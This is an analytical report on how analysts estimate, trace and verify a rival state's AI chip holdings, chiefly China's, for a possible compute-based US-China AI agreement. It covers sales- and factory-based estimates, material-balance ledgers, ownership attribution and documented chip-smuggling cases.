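# Locating and accounting for a rival state's AI chips: methods, reliability and the compute that stays missing

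## What it means to locate and account for a rival's AI chips

Locating and accounting for a rival state's AI chips means working out how many the state and its companies have, who owns them and where they are. The task comes up mainly in proposals for an AI agreement between the United States and China. Several of these proposals would limit AI development by controlling the chips it runs on, which works only if each side knows, within a tolerable margin, what chips the other has.

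### Chips, servers and data centres

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built to train and run AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend. Gaming graphics cards can do some AI work on a small scale, but counts of AI chips usually exclude them. Epoch AI, a research group whose public databases supply many of the open figures on this subject, also excludes them in its *Methodology* for estimating chip sales.

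Large AI projects need these chips in bulk because they require so much arithmetic. One H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the eight-bit number format now common in training. At that speed, it would need about 160 years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which two of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) would start to require a licence. Ten thousand H100s working in parallel would need about six days at full speed, and rather longer in practice because chips fall short of their rated speed. Developers also use their chips for research and for running finished models, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* describes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips for multiple months.

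Buyers usually install AI chips in groups. H100s commonly come eight to a server, and Nvidia's later Blackwell chips mostly come in racks of 72. Data centres house the racks and provide power and cooling. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* counts neighbouring buildings as one AI data centre if they share an owner or operator and run AI hardware; the buildings are generally less than 10 km apart. Sites vary widely in size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container, and 10,000 draw about 10 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site by computing power in Epoch AI's database, has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, and its computing equipment alone can draw 946 megawatts.

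The H100-equivalent, or H100e, is a unit of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100, used because chips differ so much in performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing the peak number of eight-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Huawei's chips count as less than one H100e each. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) converts some 600,000 Ascend 910C chips from 2025 into about 460,000 H100e.

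The unit is rough because it comes from data sheets, and real performance can differ. Inspectors also count chips, while a deal is about computing power, and the share of chips missing can differ from the share of computing power missing. Suppose a country has 500 strong chips and 500 weak ones, and each strong chip is worth four weak ones. If inspectors cannot find 100 of the strong chips, 10% of the chips are missing but 16% of the computing power is missing.

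### From an estimate to a verified chip

An invented example shows what a government can know about a rival's chips and the order in which it tends to learn it. Country A estimates from factory output, imports and company accounts that country B has a *stock* of 1,000 working AI chips. A then learns from sales records who owns 800 of them. Those chips are *traced*, which means that A knows the owner, though perhaps not the place. Satellite pictures and building permits lead A to one big data centre with 150 chips inside, and those are *located*.

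A has now traced 80% of B's chips but located only 15%. It has an owner's name but no address for 650 chips, and neither for another 200.

Then the two countries sign a deal. B *declares* 960 chips, meaning it reports them and their sites to A. A's inspectors visit the sites and confirm that 940 of the declared chips are where B said they were, so those 940 are *verified*.

| Step | What it means | Chips |
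|---|---|---|
| Estimated | A's best figure for everything B has | 1,000 |
| Traced | A knows the owner | 800 |
| Located | A knows the site, before any deal | 150 |
| Declared | B has reported the chip to A | 960 |
| Verified | A has checked that the declared chip is there | 940 |

The steps do not always come in this order. B can declare a chip that A had never traced, and a satellite image can show a data centre when no outsider knows who owns it.

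The remaining 60 chips are the unlocated compute, or residual. B declared 20 of them, but the inspectors could not find them, and B never declared the other 40. They may be running in a hidden building, broken, or lost in a warehouse, or they may never have existed, because the total of 1,000 was an estimate. The residual would be 110 if B really had 1,050 chips, and 10 if it had 950. An error of 5% in the estimated total can therefore nearly double the residual, and A cannot reduce that error by inspecting the 940 located chips again.

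The invented percentages are close to published ones for the whole world. Koopmanschap and Barten report, from Epoch AI's data, that 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips (78%) can be traced to an owning company, and that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing 15%. They write "chips", but the total matches Epoch AI's figure in H100e. Both percentages need careful interpretation.

"Traced" here means estimated statistically. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data divides total sales among companies using revenue disclosures and analysts' estimates; nobody followed individual chips. The method can account for much of the world's AI computing power because ownership is so concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025. The method is least informative about China, where an American government would want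 it to work. The 15.7 million leave out about 1.1 million that Epoch AI assigns to China without a breakdown by company. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the work also doesn't cover which countries the chips are in.

The 15% figure dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e then delivered. The database has since grown to 96 sites, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the located share at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The early figure therefore mostly reflected how far a small group had got with its search. However, it would be wrong to assume the same rise for a rival that hides its chips.

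Most of the sites are in the United States, and Epoch AI found them through news reports, permits and company statements. A government that wanted to keep a data centre secret would leave few such sources publicly available.

### What a compute-based deal would need

A compute-based deal is an agreement to limit AI development by controlling and monitoring AI chips. Chips suit this purpose because they are physical objects that need power and cooling and come from a few factories, whereas anyone with a copy of a model or its code can copy it again.

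The most detailed recent proposal for a compute-based deal between the United States and China is Plan A, the course of action in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, a team of AI forecasters, released in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains how it would work. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, so that factories ship only to licensed customers, with auditors from both sides watching. They would then locate existing chips, of which the AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5%. Finally, they would move all chips, old and new, into data centres that the other side may audit. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", and no such deal is in force.

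States need a ledger of chips because they distrust each other. Baker and colleagues point out that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot tell whether others are doing the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them behind. They divide verification into two parts. The first is to check declared uses of computing power, including whether the chips did what their owner reported and whether the resulting models meet the rules. The second is to establish that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. This second part requires a ledger, because a verifier who does not know roughly how many chips exist cannot tell whether some are missing.

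For the same reason, locating "the majority" of a rival's chips is a weak result. What a secret project can do depends on how many chips it has, and a percentage alone does not give that number. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), and that this was about a third of the country's computing power. The total would then be about 2 million H100e. If American analysts located 90% of it, which would be a very good result by the standard of the public databases, 200,000 H100e would still be missing. A twentieth of that could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about six days at its rated speed.

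The missing chips are not a random sample, because analysts find the big, well-documented sites first and a government that intends to cheat chooses which chips to hide. A ledger that is 90% complete can look the same for an honest rival and a dishonest one, but the dishonest rival may have chosen which chips make up the missing 10%.

The amount of missing compute that matters depends on what the deal forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that set a strict limit on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A hidden fleet too small to break the highest limit in any reasonable time could break the lowest a thousand times faster.

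### Three problems of enforcement

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that wherever enough capacity exists to violate an agreement, it must be under control. They derive three separate problems from this principle, each with its own test of success.

One goal is to prevent the misuse of monitored chips, so that no monitored facility breaks the agreement. This has been called preventing "escape from the control regime", a slightly confusing name because the chips may never leave the building. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work all help. If doubts remain, a crude fallback is to cut the power, which is possible because the location of every chip in question is known.

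Inspectors would also have to track each new chip through fabrication, testing and packaging until a monitored facility installs it, so that none escapes control on the way. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible today because production depends on so few firms: TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. As a fallback, governments could halt production.

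The remaining problem is finding existing chips that are hidden. Each side would declare its chips on entering the deal, which would bring most existing chips under control, and the search is for any that were left out. The crude fallback of cutting a building's power is not available here, because the building has not been found. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this problem the most likely of the three to become intractable as dangerous AI work needs fewer chips, and they observe that existing proposals focus more on monitored chips than on hidden ones.

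Hidden chips are mainly a problem at the start of a deal. When the two sides sign, they already have a large stock of chips from years when nobody was tracking them, and either side may have hidden some. If every chip made after that goes straight into a monitored facility, the hidden stock cannot grow, and it shrinks as chips wear out. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia AI chip at probably three to six years. The search may still take a long time, and the hidden chips keep working until they are found or wear out.

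All of this holds only if the control of new chips works. If new chips leak, the hidden stock refills and the search never ends. Production is growing so fast that a small percentage of one year's output could match everything a state had hidden before signing. By Epoch AI's estimate, the main chip designers sold more than 10 million H100e in 2025, out of a total of about 20 million sold by the end of that year, so about half of the world's AI computing power was less than a year old. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024.

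The condition might not hold for China. The case for tracking new chips relies on TSMC, ASML and the memory makers, which are all outside China, but China also makes its own AI chips at the Shanghai-based manufacturer SMIC. Koopmanschap and Barten say they did not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. For chips from Chinese factories, American confidence would depend on inspectors the Chinese government agreed to let in.

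## Estimating how many AI chips the rival owns

Analysts can estimate a rival's stock of AI chips from what chip companies earned or from what factories could have made. Both methods work much better for American chips than for Chinese ones.

### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI starts its estimates from the published accounts of the companies that supply most of the world's AI chips. For Nvidia, the largest seller, it takes the revenue from AI computing products ($102.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2025) and subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's managers tell investors, such as that the new Blackwell generation brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025. It then divides each model's revenue by its average price to get the number of chips.

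For example, Nvidia designed the H20, a slower chip, for China to comply with American export rules. It sold $4.6 billion of H20s in spring 2025, before the United States stopped the sales. Epoch AI estimates that an H20 cost $10,000 to $13,000 that year, so Nvidia sold between about 350,000 and 460,000 of them. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's computing speed, so all these chips together amount to only 53,000 to 69,000 H100e.

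Prices are a weak point because big customers negotiate discounts and some buy whole servers. Published figures for an H100 in 2024 ranged from $20,000 to $40,000, and Epoch AI uses $25,000 to $32,000. To account for this uncertainty, Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws each uncertain number at random from its plausible range and recalculates the estimate. Epoch AI then reports the median result and the range that holds the middle 90%.

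Nvidia's disclosures provide one good check on Epoch AI's model. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals differ by only 2%, partly because the model's overcount of Hopper chips offsets its undercount of Blackwell chips. A Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100e, so the model underestimates total computing power by roughly 7%. The check isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI took Huang's figures into account when it set the Hopper prices in its model.

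The method did worse with Amazon. Amazon designs its Trainium2 chips for its own data centres, so there are no chip sales to start from, and Epoch AI worked mainly from the size of those data centres. Its central estimate was 2.5 million chips by the end of 2025. In late January 2026 Epoch AI added a note to its data that it was "relatively confident" of more than 2 million. About a week later Amazon disclosed 1.4 million. Estimating a secretive rival's chips is more like estimating Amazon's than Nvidia's, because outsiders have no sales figures, and the rival is unlikely to disclose the real number later.

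Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges extend about 1.5-fold in either direction from the central estimate, but those for the best-documented chips are narrower. For the last quarter of 2024, the range for H100s and H200s is 580,000 to 797,000, with a central estimate of 681,000, and the range for H20s is 251,000 to 424,000, with a central estimate of 325,000. For Huawei's Ascend 910C in early 2024, the range runs from half the central estimate to double it, and Epoch AI warns readers not to take its Huawei ranges too literally.

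Sales figures also differ from a count of working chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that a sale usually counts when the chip reaches the first buyer, often a server assembler, and it can take weeks or months before the chip runs in a data centre. Chips that Nvidia has made but not sold don't count, and Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have worn out. These differences matter little for studying the industry's growth, but they do matter for a ledger under a deal, because an unsold chip in a warehouse can do the same work as a sold one.

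### Counting at the factory

Analysts can also estimate how many chips the factories could have produced, without using sales figures. An AI chip needs a logic die, cut from a silicon wafer, to do the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply the data, and advanced packaging to join the die to the memory. The supply of each limits the number of finished chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's supply of each AI chip component went to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Logic wafers are a poor guide to the number of AI chips because phones, PCs and network equipment need them too. The four companies used only about 11% of the most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging are much better guides because almost all of the supply goes into AI chips. By the end of 2025 the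 four companies were taking nearly all the HBM and 80% to 85% of TSMC's advanced packaging. An estimate of their sales must be wrong if it requires more HBM than SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron together produced.

This check is harder to apply to China. Epoch AI counts wafers from TSMC's most advanced production lines, while Chinese designers now rely largely on SMIC, which discloses much less. An analyst who knew how many wafers SMIC had processed would still need the yield, the share of dies that work. If a factory processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 dies on each, it makes 420,000 working dies at a 70% yield but only 240,000 at 40%. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, predicts that China will keep both its capacity and its yields opaque.

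Stockpiled parts also make the chips harder to count. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American export controls ended the trade. If each chip takes eight stacks, those would be enough for nearly 900,000 chips, more than Epoch AI thinks Huawei made in 2025. Huawei also imported logic dies from TSMC until the United States tightened its rules. An analyst who knew the size of these imports could calculate how many chips they were enough for, but not how many Huawei had already assembled.

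Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and relies on outside analysts, who disagree. For the Ascend 910B in 2024, the *Financial Times* reported 200,000 chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis and the broker Bernstein both estimated 450,000. Epoch AI's own figures also differ. Its *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites 200,000, but Epoch AI assumes about 400,000 in its sales data. The gap is wider for 2025. SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips of both types and Bernstein projected 700,000, while the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000.

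Epoch AI estimates about 800,000 chips for 2025, equivalent to 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. The Commerce Department's figure is 200,000 chips, which Epoch AI suspects includes only those made entirely in China. Even if all 200,000 were the stronger 910C, they would equal only about 150,000 H100e, far below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The range's reliability therefore depends on Epoch AI's guess about what the department counted.

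Secrecy seems to be a bigger obstacle to counting the chips than the fact that they are Chinese. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer listed in Shanghai, reported making 127,673 chips in 2025 and selling 117,436. Excluding small chips meant for other devices, Epoch AI estimates that about 110,000 of those sold were Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip. Its estimate for 2024, about 25,000, fits other evidence. Cambricon's top customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, provided 79% of its revenue that year, and separate reports had ByteDance buying about 20,000 of the chips, or 80% of the estimate. But a Siyuan 590 counts as only about 0.26 H100e, so the 2025 sales amount to less than 30,000 H100e. That is too few for Cambricon's good accounts to reduce the uncertainty about China as a whole by much.

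### How many chips China has

American export controls have made China's legal imports easier to count. Nvidia designed separate chips for the Chinese market, so Epoch AI can treat revenue from those chips as Chinese purchases. It also assigns all Huawei Ascend chips to China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 million H100e. This estimate excludes smuggled chips and foreign chips that Chinese companies rent. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to roughly 1.8 to 2 million H100e, about a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

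A newer estimate from customs records gives a similar share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, updated on 27 October 2026, estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72% in the United States.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article by Aqib Zakaria in the ChinaTalk newsletter, estimates China's compute at 2.8 million H100e at about the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This includes about 460,000 H100e imported legally, 452,000 smuggled, 904,000 made in China and 1,026,000 in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely. Whether the remote chips belong in China's stock depends on who controls them. A cluster that a Chinese company builds for itself in Malaysia probably counts as China's, while chips rented from an American cloud company would normally count as American.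 A deal would have to specify which side counts the remote chips, or both sides might leave out the same ones.

Without the remote chips, Zakaria's total is about 1.8 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's. But this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because Zakaria takes the figures for legal imports and Huawei's chips largely from Epoch AI.

Nick Corvino tried to check the 2.8 million figure independently in a companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, by estimating how much computing China's AI services need. Running finished models for users would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Corvino assumes that chips serving users are busy about 55% of the time, so China would need 431,000 of them. Training adds 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. Corvino then assumes that only 20% of China's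 whole fleet is in use, which gives 2.8 million again.

The match is striking, but I would be wary of it on the article's own numbers.

The 20% comes from conversations and common opinion, and using 10% or 30% instead gives 5.6 million or 1.9 million chips. The calculation also seems to count idle time twice, because Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips at work at a given moment but applies it to a figure that already includes idle chips. Dividing only the chips at work by 20% would give about 1.4 million.

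CSIS puts the United States at 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China at 4.6 million. These figures count chips rather than H100 equivalents (H100e), and many of the Chinese chips are weak. China's total consists of 790,000 A800s and H800s (earlier Nvidia models for China), 1.9 million H20s and B20s, and 1.9 million domestic chips. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, these equal 1.2 to 2.5 million H100e, depending on the mix of models.

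CSIS's figures were also projections, and they leave out smuggled chips. Some look too high. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, counts only about 240,000 A800s and H800s, and about 1.5 million H20s, whose sales stopped in April 2025.

Catalogues of known computing clusters give different shares again. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes 15% of the computing power in its dataset to China and about 75% to the United States, but the dataset does not cover all chips. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, treats Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

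| Source | Estimate for China | Unit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ownership | About 1.1 million (just over 5% of the world) | H100e | End of 2025, without smuggled or rented chips |
| Epoch AI, with smuggled chips | About 1.8–2 million | H100e | End of 2025, without rented chips |
| Epoch AI, customs records | About 10% of the world | Share of computing power | Chips added since 2022, as of October 2026 |
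| ChinaTalk, supply | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) | H100e | About the end of 2025, including 1.0 million used remotely |
| ChinaTalk, demand | 2.8 million (1.9–5.6 million) | H100e | Inferred from workloads |
| CSIS | 4.6 million | Chips | Projection for the end of 2025, without smuggled chips |

A 72% US share of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would be about 14 million H100e. CSIS's figure of 14.3 million is similar only by coincidence, because it counts chips rather than H100e. Google alone owned about 5 million H100e, more than twice Epoch AI's figure for all of China.

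Figures for the end of 2025 are already out of date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as China's whole stock at the end of 2025. China's own production is growing from a much lower base. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to provide less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

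### The material balance

A material balance is a ledger that compares the chips a country should have with the chips inspectors have found:

*expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements*

*unaccounted for = expected stock − stock found*

Nuclear inspectors use the same calculation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls the difference "material unaccounted for". At a plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid, the difference is almost never exactly zero, because measurements are imperfect and some material sticks in the pipes. A positive figure therefore doesn't prove theft, though theft is possible even when the figure is near zero. Inspectors compare the figure with the measurement error they would expect. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly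 enough for one bomb.

Chips are easier to measure than plutonium because inspectors can count them one by one. It is harder to work out how many chips inspectors should expect to find. A nuclear plant under safeguards normally starts each period with an inventory that inspectors have checked, but the first ledger of a rival's chips would start with an estimate of purchases and production that nobody monitored.

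Here is an invented ledger for a country whose chips are all of one model. The true value of each line has a 90% chance of being within the margin shown.

| Line | Chips | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 2,500,000 | ±300,000 |
| Plus production | 900,000 | ±200,000 |
| Plus imports | 1,000,000 | ±150,000 |
| Minus exports | 100,000 | ±20,000 |
| Minus retirements | 300,000 | ±100,000 |
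| Expected stock | 4,000,000 | ±400,000 |

The margins add up to 770,000, but the errors partly cancel if they are independent. The combined margin is then the square root of the sum of the squared margins, which is about 400,000, or 10% of the stock. The errors would cancel less if they had a common cause, such as one wrong price used to estimate both the opening stock and the imports.

Now suppose the country declares 3.9 million chips and inspectors find every one. That is 100,000 below the estimate of 4 million, well inside the margin of 400,000. The country must own at least the 3.9 million chips that inspectors have seen, but it could own as many as 4.4 million without leaving the margin. It could therefore be hiding anywhere from zero to 500,000 chips, so the ledger alone can't establish whether a hidden cluster exists.

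A gap of 100,000 chips would stand out only if the estimate's margin of error were smaller than 100,000, or 2.5% of the stock. Public estimates for China are far less precise. ChinaTalk's 90% range runs from 36% below its central figure to 71% above it. Random inspections of declared sites would not narrow that range.

Better records of past sales, imports and factory output would narrow the estimate, but the rival holds many of those records. Scrapped chips would also need to be documented, because a chip scrapped without proof leaves the same gap in the count as a hidden one. Once inspectors have verified the declared chips, they can use that count as the starting stock for the next ledger. Later ledgers could then be nearly exact for the monitored chips, but not for any that the rival hid before the deal.

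## Tracing chips from the factory to their owners

An estimate of a rival's total stock of chips doesn't identify who has them. To find out, analysts follow the records made as a chip passes from one buyer to the next. These records are good for a few very large American companies but poor for small buyers in Asia, through whom most of the chips smuggled to China seem to have passed.

### The paper trail

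Suppose an Nvidia chip ends up in a Malaysian data centre. Nvidia may have sold it to a server maker such as the American company Supermicro, which built it into a server and sold the server to a cloud company, perhaps through a reseller. The cloud company then installed the server and now rents out its computing power. Nvidia's books cover the first sale and Supermicro's the second. After that, investigators depend mostly on government records.

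An export licence is the most useful of these records because the applicant has to name the end user. But exporters apply for licences only where the law requires them. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that set licensing requirements for AI chips worldwide. According to Quartz (2026), Chinese AI companies may then have bought advanced Nvidia chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A year later the US Commerce Department issued guidance that the licence requirement covers foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, and said this had been the rule since 2023. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that the number of chips exported in the meantime is unclear. There are no licence files from which to count them.

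Customs records cover more shipments but in less detail. The exporting and importing countries each record a shipment, so analysts can compare the two entries, but the product codes are broad. Nvidia files its servers under one code and its accelerators and graphics cards under another, and Tom's Hardware points out that the codes alone cannot distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops.

Company registers show who formally owns a buyer but may not show who controls it. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that press reports describe as Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, imported $4.6 billion of it between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, studied Megaspeed's corporate records and found a web of ultimate owners, but said only that they "may have ties" to China.

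Investigators usually lose track of chips after the first or second sale. The chip maker knows its customer and the customs office knows the importer, but a later resale within the same country may be recorded only in a private invoice. Epoch AI finds that most smuggled chips appear to have gone through server makers or smaller cloud companies based in Asia.

### Seven companies and a remainder

In the public baseline, which Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI's data, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e have a known owner. China's share is just over 5% in H100e, but it would be larger in physical chips because so many of its chips are weak H20s.

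The 15.7 million H100e appear to belong to seven companies, whose holdings add up to that figure. The five largest American cloud and internet companies own 71% of the total, or about 14.3 million. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has about 850,000, and Elon Musk's xAI has about 550,000.

The quality of the evidence varies across the seven. CoreWeave, a publicly traded company, disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. It then reported its megawatts every quarter, so Epoch AI could estimate its holdings at the end of 2025 to within a few percent (811,000 to 866,000 H100e). There is no such count for Microsoft or Amazon. Nvidia tells investors only that its five biggest customers bring in a little over half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against the companies'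 reported spending on equipment.

That leaves about 4.5 million H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, not all of them known. Tesla, one of the known owners, reported 120,000 H100e in 2025. Dozens of smaller cloud companies probably hold much of the rest, along with projects that governments outside the United States have promoted.

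Epoch AI assumes that none of the chips Nvidia credited to its largest customers went to China, so the smuggled chips should also be in this last group, the owners for whom the records are worst. If Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate is right, about a fifth of the 3.36 million H100e were in China.

The 1.12 million H100e are attributed to China as a whole, with no company named as owner. American export licences and customs records can't be used to identify the buyers of the Huawei chips among them, because those chips never crossed a border. An American government would need Huawei's sales records, obtained either through intelligence or through the deal itself.

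The newest public count by owner is Epoch AI's, which ends with the last quarter of 2025. Its customs-based figures from October 2026 give shares by country, not by owner. Many chips have moved since the ownership count ended. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. An H200 counts as one H100e, so these chips would equal more than half of the total that Epoch AI's ownership data give China. Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports, so anyone counting China's chips at the time would have had to decide whether to include those in Hong Kong.

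### Smuggling as a test of tracing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so smugglers have good reason to mislead anyone tracing the chips. Epoch AI estimated in two ways that 660,000 H100e (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about 466,000 physical chips, had been smuggled. One method is based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and the other on chips for sale inside China.

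The first method starts from court documents and press investigations. Epoch AI lists twelve cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of the total.

The Supermicro case is the larger, at about 141,000 H100e. American prosecutors charged several employees with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. The indictment says that most of the front company's orders went to China, but it explicitly states only that $510 million worth arrived, in April and May 2025. Prosecutors noted that the company lacked the capacity to store or use the servers it was buying. An investigator could have noticed this by comparing the order book with a list of the company's data centres.

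Megaspeed is the other, at about 111,000 H100e, and the evidence is a mismatch between two counts. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed equipment equivalent to about 86,000. This is a material balance for a single company, and like other material balances, it can't show where the missing 50,000 chips went. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

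The other ten cases total less than 30,000 H100e. In one, the Hao Global case, a plea deal supports the belief that 1,776 H100s reached China. Most of the allegations behind the 282,000 figure have not been proven in court.

Epoch AI discounts the allegations for possible errors, then scales them up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that about 25% of diverted computing power has been detected and arrives at a median of 530,000 H100e. These figures imply that roughly 130,000 H100e of the documented cases remain after the discount. If only 10% had been detected, the same 130,000 would imply a total of 1.3 million, and if 80% had, about 160,000. Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud in choosing the 25%, but these crimes may not resemble chip smuggling. It also seems unsure how high the share could be, since it gives the top of its plausible range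 as 80% in the text and 60% in a note.

The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers for that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import outside the open market. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

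Epoch AI combines the methods by averaging random draws from both, with more weight on the first. This makes the final range look more certain than it is. Its lower end of 290,000 is higher than that of either method alone (180,000 and 230,000), because a low draw from one method is usually averaged with a higher draw from the other. That is reasonable if the two methods' errors are independent, but otherwise the true range is wider.

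Agreement with earlier estimates adds little support because the estimates aren't independent. The seller-counting method comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. Its estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e starts from that figure.

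Customs data provide a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro servers' value per H100e, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100e. Some of it may have been ordinary servers, and some of the chips may already be counted in the twelve cases, so adding it to the total could overcount. The difference still makes the lowest estimates harder to believe.

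Searching for individual transactions turns up far less. C4ADS searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data, it found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the true volume, and they must, because together they are worth less than 1% of the Supermicro case. They are more useful for identifying who wants the chips than for estimating how many there are. Most of the universities and institutes have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

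Governments have also tracked or seized shipments in transit. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to be diverted. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 server units at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), which gives the value in Singapore dollars. In October Malaysia announced that it had stopped another consignment, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). In both Malaysian cases the paperwork described the servers as ordinary components. A tracker or a seizure can establish where one shipment was going, and may lead to the people behind it. But officials choose these shipments because they already suspect them,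 so the results can't be scaled up to estimate the total diverted.

### A loss that outsiders could bound but not locate

The smuggled chips make up only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which is small enough to ignore in a study of the global industry. But for a deal, the relevant total is China's, and an American official who counted only legal sales and Chinese production would have missed about a third of it.

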